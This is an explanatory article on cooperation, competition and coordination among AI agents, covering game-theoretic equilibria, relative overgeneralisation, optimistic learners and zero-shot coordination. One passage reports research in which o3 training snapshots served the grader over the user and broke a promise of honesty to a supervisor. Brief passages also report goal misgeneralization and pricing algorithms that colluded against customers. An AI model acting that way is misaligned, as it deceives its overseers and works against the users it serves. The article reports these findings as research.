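# Cooperation and competition among AI agents with shared, mixed and opposed objectives

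## What does it mean for agents to have shared, mixed or opposed objectives?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that act in the same environment, so the result for each depends on what the others do. An agent is any program that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a self-driving car, a pricing algorithm at a petrol station, or a language model with a task and some tools. Some groups of agents work for one owner on one task, while others serve different owners, who may compete for the same customers or the same stretch of road. Researchers therefore sort multi-agent problems by whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping, or completely opposed.

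Most of the concepts come from game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Game theory, a branch of mathematics and economics, studies which outcomes are possible when every participant chooses well for itself. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs that learn by trial and error, each adjusting its behaviour to raise a numerical score. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between the two vocabularies, treats them as two views of one object. Game theory defines a rational outcome, and reinforcement learning provides a procedure by which an agent could reach it. More recent experiments put language models into the same kinds of games and give them their goals in words.

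### Rewards, joint actions and equilibrium

A reward function is the rule that scores an agent's results. Game theorists call it a payoff or utility function. When several agents act together, each agent's score depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all their actions.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Two agents each start with 1 point and choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2. If both cooperate, each ends with 2 points, and if both defect, each keeps 1. If only one defects, the defector ends with 3 and the cooperator with 0.

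A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. In a small game, we can find the equilibria by checking every joint action. At mutual cooperation, either agent would raise its reward from 2 to 3 by defecting. When only one agent cooperates, it would raise its reward from 0 to 1 by defecting too. At mutual defection, an agent that switched to cooperation alone would lower its reward from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

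Some games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever the two agents show, the loser would gain by switching. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents can randomise. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads with probability one half at equilibrium.

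Equilibrium is about incentives, and an outcome can be an equilibrium without being good. Two other tests assess how good an outcome is. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another is better for at least one agent and worse for none. Mutual cooperation dominates mutual defection, since both agents get 2 instead of 1. Nothing dominates the lopsided outcomes, because the defector has the highest reward in the game and any other outcome would lower it. The Pareto test is therefore quite permissive. It rules out only mutual defection and accepts outcomes that leave one agent with nothing.

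Total welfare, the sum of all the rewards, ranks all the outcomes: 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for each lopsided outcome and 2 for mutual defection. This ranking requires the extra assumption that a point for one agent is worth as much as a point for another. By this measure, the only equilibrium, mutual defection, is also the worst outcome. Garrido-Merchán finds the same in a version with somewhat different payoffs, where the equilibrium has a total of 2 and mutual cooperation a total of 6. A designer who asks only that agents "reach equilibrium" has in effect chosen the lower total. A social dilemma is a game with this structure, in which each agent gains by defecting yet all do better if all cooperate.

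### From common payoffs to pure conflict

In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward for every combination of choices. This is the only setting in which "optimal" has an undisputed meaning, because whatever is best for one agent is best for all. Such a game requires the agents to have identical objectives. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric objectives but not identical ones, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Two members of a team that wins or loses together do have identical objectives, at least if neither cares who scores.

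A zero-sum game is the opposite case, in which one agent's gain always equals the others' loss. Matching pennies is an example. The total payoff never changes, so no outcome can be better for one agent without being worse for another.

Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, where interests overlap in part and conflict in part. Hammond and colleagues place the vast majority of real strategic interactions here. The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs here too, and for two agents it is possible to say exactly how much of each ingredient a game contains. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that every two-player game is the sum of one common-payoff game and one zero-sum game. Writing u1 and u2 for the two rewards:

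u1 = (u1 + u2)/2 + (u1 − u2)/2

u2 = (u1 + u2)/2 − (u1 − u2)/2

The first term is the same for both agents, and the second has opposite signs. No other split of this form exists. If u1 = c + d and u2 = c − d, then adding the two equations fixes c and subtracting them fixes d. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the split looks like this:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Rewards | Total welfare | Common part | Conflict part for agent 1 |
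|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose agent 2 cooperates. Cooperating as well raises the common part of agent 1's reward from 1.5 to 2, while defecting raises the conflict part from 0 to 1.5. These differences are the same if agent 2 defects, so defecting always gives agent 1 a total reward that is higher by 1. The agents have a shared interest in cooperating, but their competing interest is three times as large. Giving each agent a share of the other's reward shrinks the conflict part, and once the share is large enough, cooperating becomes the better choice.

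Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two parties could achieve by agreement. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they divide the customers equally if they pick the same place. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, total earnings would rise from $400 to $680, but vendor 2's own would fall from $100 to $80. That arrangement maximizes the common part, at $340 each. The conflict part, played as a separate zero-sum game, is worth $100 to vendor 1. Adding $100 to vendor 1's share and subtracting it from vendor 2's gives them $440 and $240. They can reach these amounts if vendor 1 takes the beach, vendor 2 takes the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160.

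The solution depends on binding agreements, side payments and rewards that work like money. The split into common and conflict parts also depends on the last condition. Doubling all of agent 2's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes neither agent's best choice, but it raises the pull of the common part on agent 1 from 0.5 to 1.5 and that of the conflict part from 1.5 to 2.5. The sizes of the two parts are therefore meaningful only if the agents' rewards share a unit.

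*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) and *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) decompose games differently. Both first separate out the part of each agent's reward that its own choice cannot affect, such as the 2 points it gets when the other agent cooperates. The reason is that this part does not affect what the equilibria are, though Candogan and colleagues stress that it greatly affects how good they are.

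### Three meanings of "objective"

In game theory, an agent's reward describes everything it cares about, so "the agent's objective" is unambiguous. For a trained AI system, the phrase can mean the reward used in training, the instruction in a prompt, or the goal inferred from the system's behaviour. These often agree, but experiments have shown that any two of them can differ.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the goal an agent pursues can differ from the one its training reward was meant to teach. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the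 coin and ran to the end of the level, which suggests that its goal had never been the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Two agents can therefore train on the same reward, score equally well, and still pursue different goals once conditions change.

Language models also have an instructed objective, the goal someone tells them to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when this objective conflicts with what training rewards, using snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number while a block of data shows that the automatic grader rewards even ones. The model ignores the user's request and does what the grader rewards.

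To measure this systematically, the team fine-tuned copies of the model on made-up documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, which suggests that sensitivity to the grader grew during training. These snapshots are not the product that OpenAI released, and the company has since replaced o3 with newer models. But the method shows a general difficulty in telling whether a model serves the grader or the user, since its behavior is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

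Agents can also fail to follow an instruction when no reward competes with it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's revenue, in a setting where passing on information neither helped nor hurt the sender. Averaged over five play-throughs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the achievable result, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%. All three are 2025 models that newer ones have overtaken. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that had to reach a goal square in a grid but, in 17% of play-throughs, picked up a key that opened nothing. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt did not fully suppress this association.

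It remains to say how one reads a goal off behaviour. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave the models 24 different personas, for example a purely self-interested one, and had them play three social dilemmas against a scripted partner. They then looked for the weights that best explain the choices in a formula which, up to a scaling constant, reads:

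U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the agent's own payoff, Y is the partner's, and E is an environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e set how much money, equality and the environment count. Altruism, a, is the share of the money weight placed on the partner's payoff. At a = 0 the money weight falls entirely on the agent's own payoff, and at a = 0.5 it is split equally between the two. Two agents with a = 0.5 and no other concerns would in effect play a common-payoff game, even if their individual payoffs differed.

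The inferred weights broadly followed the persona instructions, but diverged from them in ways that varied by model and game. Weights fitted in one dilemma also helped predict choices in the others. The researchers separately elicited preferences using standard choice tasks from behavioural economics. These preferences did not consistently predict play, so asking a model what it values is a weak guide to what it will do when its aims conflict.

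Behaviour is limited evidence of an agent's preferences. An agent may contribute little to a common fund because it is indifferent to its partner, fails to plan ahead or gives little weight to later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate factors such as planning and the weight on later rounds together with the preferences. They also told the model the partner's rule, which removes most of the uncertainty about what the partner will do. The same action would be harder to interpret if two agents had to predict each other.

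### Stable, good and recurring outcomes

An outcome can be stable (an equilibrium), good (by the Pareto test or by total welfare), or repeatable (it recurs when someone runs the same set-up again). It can have any one of these properties without the other two.

If two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma by each tossing a fair coin, they both cooperate in one run out of four on average. This outcome has the highest total welfare, but it is not stable, because either agent would have gained by defecting. In the other three runs, at least one agent defects.

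In a game that economists call the battle of the sexes, a stable outcome can be poor for both agents. Two agents choose between opera and football. If both choose opera, agent 1 gets 2 points and agent 2 gets 1; if both choose football, the rewards are reversed; if they choose differently, both get nothing. In one of the game's three Nash equilibria, each agent picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, but they choose differently in 5 of 9 plays on average. Each earns an average of 2/3 of a point, less than the 1 point that the less favoured agent gets when they match. Garrido-Merchán concludes that convergence to a Nash equilibrium is not a performance claim, because in this game it is compatible with a reward of 2/3 and with a reward of 2.

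Finally, two delivery robots might repeatedly meet head-on in a corridor, one programmed to always step to its right and the other to always step to its left. They would block each other every time, even though this is bad for both and either robot could end it by changing sides alone.

Reliability is best understood as how often repeated runs of a set-up reach a good outcome, and how much their results vary, because repeating an outcome is not valuable in itself. In this literature, "run" can mean either one complete play-through of a simulation or one complete training process. A set-up may be reliable in one sense but not the other. For example, two agents may cooperate in every game they play after one training process and in none after the next.

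### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how the agents' objectives relate to each other.

Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but fail to reach a good joint outcome. The robots in the corridor are an example, if both only need to get past. The report includes a test of this kind with two copies of GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on American driving rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. Each convention works well among drivers who share it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect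 such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, except where they lack the time or a channel to do so.

The paper defines conflict as any Pareto-dominated outcome of a mixed-motive game. This is broader than the everyday meaning and covers overfishing as well as war. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as conflict. The outcome in which one agent takes 3 and leaves the other with 0 does not, because no other outcome dominates it, so the definition depends on whether an outcome is wasteful, not whether it is unfair. The paper expresses less hope that greater capability will help here, since the tension lies in the objectives themselves and more capable agents may pursue them more effectively.

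Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically because it harms a third party. According to a study cited in the report, margins rose by 28% in markets with two petrol stations after German stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. If the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma are sellers and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, mutual cooperation is still the best outcome for the pair, but their customers pay more. Whether an outcome is good therefore depends on whose rewards are counted. The scheme has no category for fully opposed agents that ought to cooperate, because agents in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain jointly.

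Whether a failure counts as miscoordination or conflict can depend on what "objective" means. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the ten copies of o3 shared one instruction, but each earned revenue only from its own tasks. Their poor result is miscoordination if the objective is the shared instruction, but conflict if it is each copy's own score, since more sharing could have left some copies better off and none worse off. Hammond and colleagues recommend communication and common conventions to address miscoordination, and incentives and ways to build trust to address conflict.

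## Does an identical reward lead agents to the best joint outcome?

When all agents receive the same reward, their interests don't conflict, and the best joint action is always stable. Agents that learn separately can still settle on a much worse joint action, because each judges its own actions while its partners are still learning.

### What an identical reward guarantees

In a common-payoff game with a finite number of joint actions, the joint action with the highest reward is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent alone changes its action, the resulting joint action cannot have a higher reward. Every agent receives the same reward, so that agent gains nothing by changing.

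The agents can start from any joint action and change actions one at a time, each changing only when doing so strictly raises its reward. Every change raises the reward of the whole group, so no joint action can recur. Since the number of joint actions is finite, the changes must stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing alone. Two agents with three actions each have nine joint actions, so they stop after at most eight changes. In matching pennies, by contrast, the loser can always gain by switching, so play cycles forever.

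In game theory, a potential is a quantity that tracks every agent's gains. In a common-payoff game, the shared reward is a potential. Garrido-Merchán describes having a potential as the property that gives the strongest convergence guarantee for agents that do not coordinate.

Neither argument shows that the agents stop at the best equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, and agents that improve their actions one at a time stop at the first one they reach. Making separate rewards more alike can even add poor equilibria, as a later section explains. The problem arises because each agent controls only its own part of the joint action. A single controller that chose both agents' actions could compare the nine possible rewards and pick the largest.

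### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that researchers still use to study this problem. Each cell below shows the reward both agents receive, and the margins show each action's average reward against a partner that chooses at random.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C | Agent 1's average |
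|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The game has two equilibria in fixed actions: (A, A), worth 11, and (B, B), worth 7.

Claus and Boutilier studied agents that use Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps an estimate Q of each action's value. After each play, the agent moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward r it received:

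Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an estimate. An independent learner estimates the value of its own actions only and ignores what its partner did. Early in training, both agents choose roughly at random, so their estimates approach the averages in the margins of the table. C has the highest average for both agents, so they begin to play (C, C) for a reward of 5.

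(C, C) is not an equilibrium. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) describes how the agents move away from it. While agent 2 plays C, agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B. Agent 2 can then raise it from 6 to 7 by also switching to B. The agents stay at (B, B) because if either switches to A alone, both receive −30. To avoid that penalty, they would have to switch to A in the same play, and neither has a reason to do so.

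Continued experimentation is little help, because the agents leave C only once they have nearly stopped experimenting, when they are unlikely to discover (A, A). Suppose agent 2 mostly plays C but tries A and B with probability d each. Agent 1 then earns 6 − 35d on average from B and 5 − 10d from C, so it moves to B only when d is below 4%. By the same calculation, agent 2 then moves to B only when agent 1 tries each of its other actions less than 2.7% of the time. At that rate, the two agents try A together about once in 1,400 plays. Even when they do, a rare reward of 11 does little to offset the many rewards of −30. If agent 2 chose only between A and B, it would have to play A more than 47% of the time before A looked better than B to agent 1.

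An agent that also observes its partner's actions does not necessarily do better. Claus and Boutilier tested such agents, called joint-action learners, which keep a separate estimate for each joint action and can therefore learn that (A, A) yields 11. But a joint-action learner chooses its own action by weighting these estimates by how often its partner has taken each action, which gives much the same average as before. In a simple game with two equally good equilibria, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent ones.

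In a second game from the same paper, the penalty game, two joint actions pay 10, a safe one pays 2, and mixing up the two good ones costs a penalty k:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1: B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, A and C each earn (10 + k)/3 on average and B earns 2/3, so B has the highest average reward whenever the penalty k is below −8. Over 100 training runs per setting, the learners reached a 10-point equilibrium less often as the penalty grew. With a penalty of −100, they were almost certain to end at the 2-point equilibrium.

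More data does not solve the problem either. Policy-gradient learners adjust the probability of each action in the direction that raises expected reward. In most of the games in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025), that direction initially leads away from the best joint action, even when computed without sampling error. One of these games requires agents to push a boulder together and penalises an agent that pushes alone. At the start of training the others are unlikely to join in, so an agent learns to avoid the boulder. To study sampling error in isolation, the researchers had to rescale the rewards so that raising expected reward led towards the best joint action.

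### Relative overgeneralisation and risk dominance

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's part of the worse equilibrium does better when paired with arbitrary actions by the others.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. Each agent earns 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses A with probability p, then A earns an average of 3p − 6(1 − p) and either other action earns −6p. A is therefore the better choice only when p is above 2/5, but a partner choosing uniformly at random picks A only 1/3 of the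 time.

Agents with an identical reward can miss the best joint outcome even without large penalties. In an example from Wei and Luke, two agents each choose a, b or c. Both receive 10 if they both choose a, and 0 if only one does. The reward is 5 for (b, b), 6 for (b, c) or (c, b), and 7 for (c, c). Averaged over the other agent's three actions, the reward is 3.33 for a, 3.67 for b and 4.33 for c, so the agents tend towards (c, c) and receive 7 instead of 10.

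The best joint outcome is harder to find with more agents. In a game with three actions per agent and one good joint action, a random partner plays its part in that joint action one time in three. Nine random partners all do so about once in 20,000 plays. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore includes a three-agent climbing game when testing whether learners find the best equilibrium.

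One possible explanation for all this is that the agents choose safety over reward, an idea that game theory makes precise. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every agent. In a two-agent, two-action game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses that each agent would suffer by deviating alone. If the game is symmetric, the risk-dominant equilibrium's action is also the better reply to a partner that chooses at random.

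The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters who pursue a stag together get 4 each, and two who hunt hares get 3 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 2 from the hare equilibrium. Hunting hares is risk-dominant because the product of the two hunters' losses is 4 there, compared with 1 for the stag equilibrium.

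The stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, since the hunters' rewards differ when their choices do. In a two-action common-payoff game, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant too, and a random partner cannot make both agents prefer the worse one. Let R be the shared reward, with (A, A) worth more than (B, B). For both agents to prefer B against a random partner, we would need:

R(B, A) + R(B, B) > R(A, A) + R(A, B)

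R(A, B) + R(B, B) > R(A, A) + R(B, A)

Adding the two lines gives R(B, B) > R(A, A), which contradicts the assumption. This is why Wei and Luke say that relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per agent.

In the climbing game, deviating from (A, A) to B lowers the reward by 41 points and deviating from (B, B) to A lowers it by 37, so (A, A) is risk-dominant when we compare only these two equilibria. The agents fail to reach (A, A) because of C, which is safer than both A and B against a random partner. If they start at (C, C) and change one agent's action at a time to improve the reward, they end up at (B, B). Relative overgeneralisation and risk dominance both concern how an action performs against an unpredictable partner, but with three or more actions they can favour different equilibria.

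The distinction affects how far one can generalise from the stag hunt. Garrido-Merchán analyses that game under log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time revises its action. The agent usually picks the action with the highest reward given its partner's current action, but it sometimes makes a mistake, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. As mistakes become very rare, the agents hunt hares more than 99.99% of the time. He concludes that independent learners that keep exploring select the equilibrium that is most robust to a partner's mistakes, which may not be the best one.

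With an identical reward, the same rule has the opposite long-run result, because the joint action with the highest potential, which the rule favours, is now the best one. If an agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(sr), where r is its reward and s sets how strongly it avoids mistakes, then at s = 1 the agents spend 97% of their time at (A, A) in the climbing game. They can escape from (B, B) by moving through (B, C), (C, C) and (C, A), where the reward is 6, 5 and 0, but this can take extremely long. At s = 3, agent 2 moves from (C, C) to (C, A) only about once in three million revisions, so a training run of ordinary length could end long before the agents found the best equilibrium.

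### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

Averaging over a partner's early behaviour causes the problem, so one remedy is an optimistic learner, which judges each action by the best reward it has produced and ignores worse results. In the climbing game, its estimates for A, B and C become 11, 7 and 5 for agent 1 and 11, 7 and 6 for agent 2, so both agents choose A. Lauer and Riedmiller introduced this method in 2000 as distributed Q-learning and proved that it finds the best joint policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

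Hysteretic learners, introduced in 2007, are less extreme. They use the full learning rate when a result is better than expected and a smaller one when it is worse. The estimate settles between the average and the maximum, where upward and downward corrections balance. These estimates can be calculated for the climbing game with a random partner and small learning rates. Both agents rank A first as long as the lower rate is less than about 14% of the higher one. At 10%, for example, agent 2's estimates are 6.7 for A and 5.4 for C, so it chooses A.

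Lenient learners start out optimistic and become less so with experience. Each action has a temperature T that falls every time the agent takes it, and the agent ignores a disappointing result with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant. Early on, it ignores most bad results, and later it learns from nearly all of them, so its estimates become ordinary averages. Leniency has to last until the agents have largely settled on A, because if agent 1 divides its remaining choices evenly between B and C, it must play A at least 65% of the time for A to have the highest average for agent 2.

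Optimism can mislead agents when rewards are noisy. Palmer and colleagues describe a version of the climbing game in which (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner remembers the 14 and prefers B to A. Both agents then choose B and receive 7 on average instead of the 11 from (A, A). Hysteretic learners are also prone to this error, but lenient learners resist it better because they eventually average their rewards.

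Lenient learners have difficulty when a task has many steps and random events. Palmer and colleagues built the climbing game into a simulated world where two firefighters must each make an irrevocable choice before putting out a fire. Hysteretic and lenient agents mostly did well when they could see each other choose, but settled on worse outcomes when they could not. Lenient agents that stayed optimistic for too long were misled by lucky rewards, and those that began averaging too early returned to relative overgeneralisation. The researchers instead tried discarding episodes whose total reward fell outside the range seen when the agents had coordinated. Agents using this method consistently found the best outcome, with and without noisy rewards.

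### Results for standard and optimistic algorithms

The clearest comparison comes from *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), in which agents play the same matrix game 25 times per episode, a format taken from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). The main baseline was MAPPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm for groups of agents, which makes an action more likely when its result was better than expected and less likely when it was worse. The optimistic version, OptiMAPPO, skips the updates that make actions less likely, so it never penalises an action because a partner failed to cooperate. Other baselines included HAPPO and HATRPO, which update the agents in sequence, and MAVEN and NA-MAPPO, which add exploration.

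| Algorithm | Climbing game | Penalty game, k = 0 | Penalty game, k = −25 to −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| HAPPO | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| HATRPO | 150 | 250 | 50 |
| MAVEN | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| NA-MAPPO | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| OptiMAPPO | 275 | 250 | 250 |
| Best possible | 275 | 250 | 250 |

A return of 175 over 25 plays is 7 per play, the value of (B, B). In the penalty game, the standard algorithms get 2 per play, the reward for the safe action, at every negative k tested. They reach the optimum only when there is no penalty. This agrees with the earlier calculation that B looks best once k is below −8. The extra exploration in MAVEN and NA-MAPPO makes no difference. With only three actions, agents easily find A, but they usually get a bad result when they try it.

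These algorithms date from 2019 to 2024, so the table doesn't measure what current methods can do. Researchers still use the climbing game. *QSIM* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether a newer method can escape a poor equilibrium.

Zhao and colleagues also tested OptiMAPPO on more complex tasks, including the cooking game Overcooked and simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. Across all 19 tasks in the study, it beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest. In one kitchen, one of HAPPO's two agents made all the deliveries, while OptiMAPPO's agents learned to circulate and share the work. These results are weaker evidence about relative overgeneralisation than the matrix games, because nobody has listed the equilibria of the larger tasks, and Zhao and colleagues only speculate that relative overgeneralisation explains the gap.

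Optimism also had drawbacks in these experiments. OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks, because it discards the information in bad results. Hysteretic learning combined with deep neural networks did even worse. Such networks already tend to overestimate the value of actions, and optimism adds to the error. In the two kitchens where the team varied the degree of optimism, the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst play. OptiMAPPO avoids this problem, but Zhao and colleagues left noisy rewards for future work.

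### Optimism as risk-seeking

The methods so far adjust learning rules by hand. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive optimism from an explicit objective. An ordinary learner is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average reward. A risk-seeking one gives extra weight to the chance of a high reward. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the value of an uncertain reward r is:

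V = (1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

E is the average over everything uncertain, including the partner's action. As β approaches zero, V approaches the ordinary average, and as β grows, V approaches the maximum. Varying β therefore covers the whole range between the average-based and the fully optimistic learner. The paper also shows that V equals the best result an agent could expect if the group's behaviour shifted in a favourable direction, minus a penalty for the size of the shift. In this sense, a risk-seeking agent assumes its partners will do somewhat better than they currently do.

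In the climbing game with a random partner, a β of 0.15 gives agent 2 a value of 4.9 for A and 4.1 for C, compared with average rewards of −6.3 and 3.7. Both agents rank A first once β exceeds about 0.13. But when the reward for (B, B) is randomly 14 or 0, a learner with β above about 0.22 values that gamble more highly than a guaranteed 11. It would then prefer the worse equilibrium even if it knew that its partner would match either choice.

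This kind of optimism does not remove the poor equilibria. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for agents that do not randomise, the learning rule's possible end points are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. So (B, B) is still a possible end point, and β only affects which end point the agents are likely to reach from a given start.

The first test of the idea was a small grid world with a good equilibrium next to penalties and a worse but safer equilibrium. Risk-neutral agents spent most of their time at the safer equilibrium, and optimistic agents at the better one. The second test was a simulation in which two agents tilt a table to keep a ball centred. Over 10 training runs per method, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 on average, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation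 fell from 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning to 1.6 for the best optimistic setting, which suggests that on this task optimism improved reliability more than the average score.

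## Can agents trained separately on the same reward work together?

The learners in the previous section played with their training partners. But two companies might separately train driving agents on the same reward, and those agents would first meet on the road. They can fail together even if each training run succeeded, because there are often several equally good ways of acting together under the same reward, and the agents may have learned different ones.

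### One reward, two conventions

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each swerves to its own left or its own right. Both agents receive 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Left-left and right-right are both Nash equilibria with the highest possible reward, so the agents cannot get stuck at a poor equilibrium as they did in the climbing game. A convention is an arbitrary choice that works only if partners share it.

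Self-play tests an agent with the partner it trained with, and cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Here every training run ends with both agents on one side, so the self-play score is 1. If a share p of the training runs settles on left, the average cross-play score is:

p² + (1 − p)²

The probability that two separately trained agents follow the same convention is 0.5 when there are two equally likely conventions, and 0.82 when 90% of training runs settle on one of them. With ten equally likely conventions, it would be 0.1.

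Each trained pair is stable in the game-theoretic sense, meaning that neither agent can earn more by changing its own strategy while its partner's stays fixed. This doesn't show that either agent would work well with a different partner. Even if every training run produces a stable pair that earns the maximum reward, pairing agents trained separately on that same reward can cut the average reward in half.

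A game may also offer a safe action that needs no convention. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give this example, where each cell is the reward both agents receive:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1: B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1: C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

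Self-play training leads to (A, A) or (B, B), for a reward of 2. When agents from different training runs are paired, they match half the time and average 0. Agents that play C receive 1 with any partner, so C is the best available choice for agents that have not trained together, even though a fixed team would do better with (A, A) or (B, B).

### Hanabi and Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) named this problem zero-shot coordination. The agents must work together the first time they meet, without having trained together or communicated beforehand. Their designers may agree in advance on a learning method, but not on the conventions it should produce.

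The usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card for a maximum of 25. Three misplayed cards end the game. A player can use a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. These tokens are scarce, so agents that train together learn to give hints extra meanings. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) call these meanings "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this as "play your second card".

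Other-Play prevents some of these conventions by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping A and B in the table above or exchanging red and blue in Hanabi. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when agent 1 follows policy π₁ and agent 2 follows π₂. Other-Play instead maximises the average over all symmetries φ:

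E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

An agent that always plays A now faces a partner that plays A half the time and B half the time, so it averages 0. Always playing C still earns 1, so Other-Play selects C. In Hanabi, Other-Play shows each agent its own random recolouring of the cards during training. An agent can't learn that "red" means "discard" if its partner sees the same card as green.

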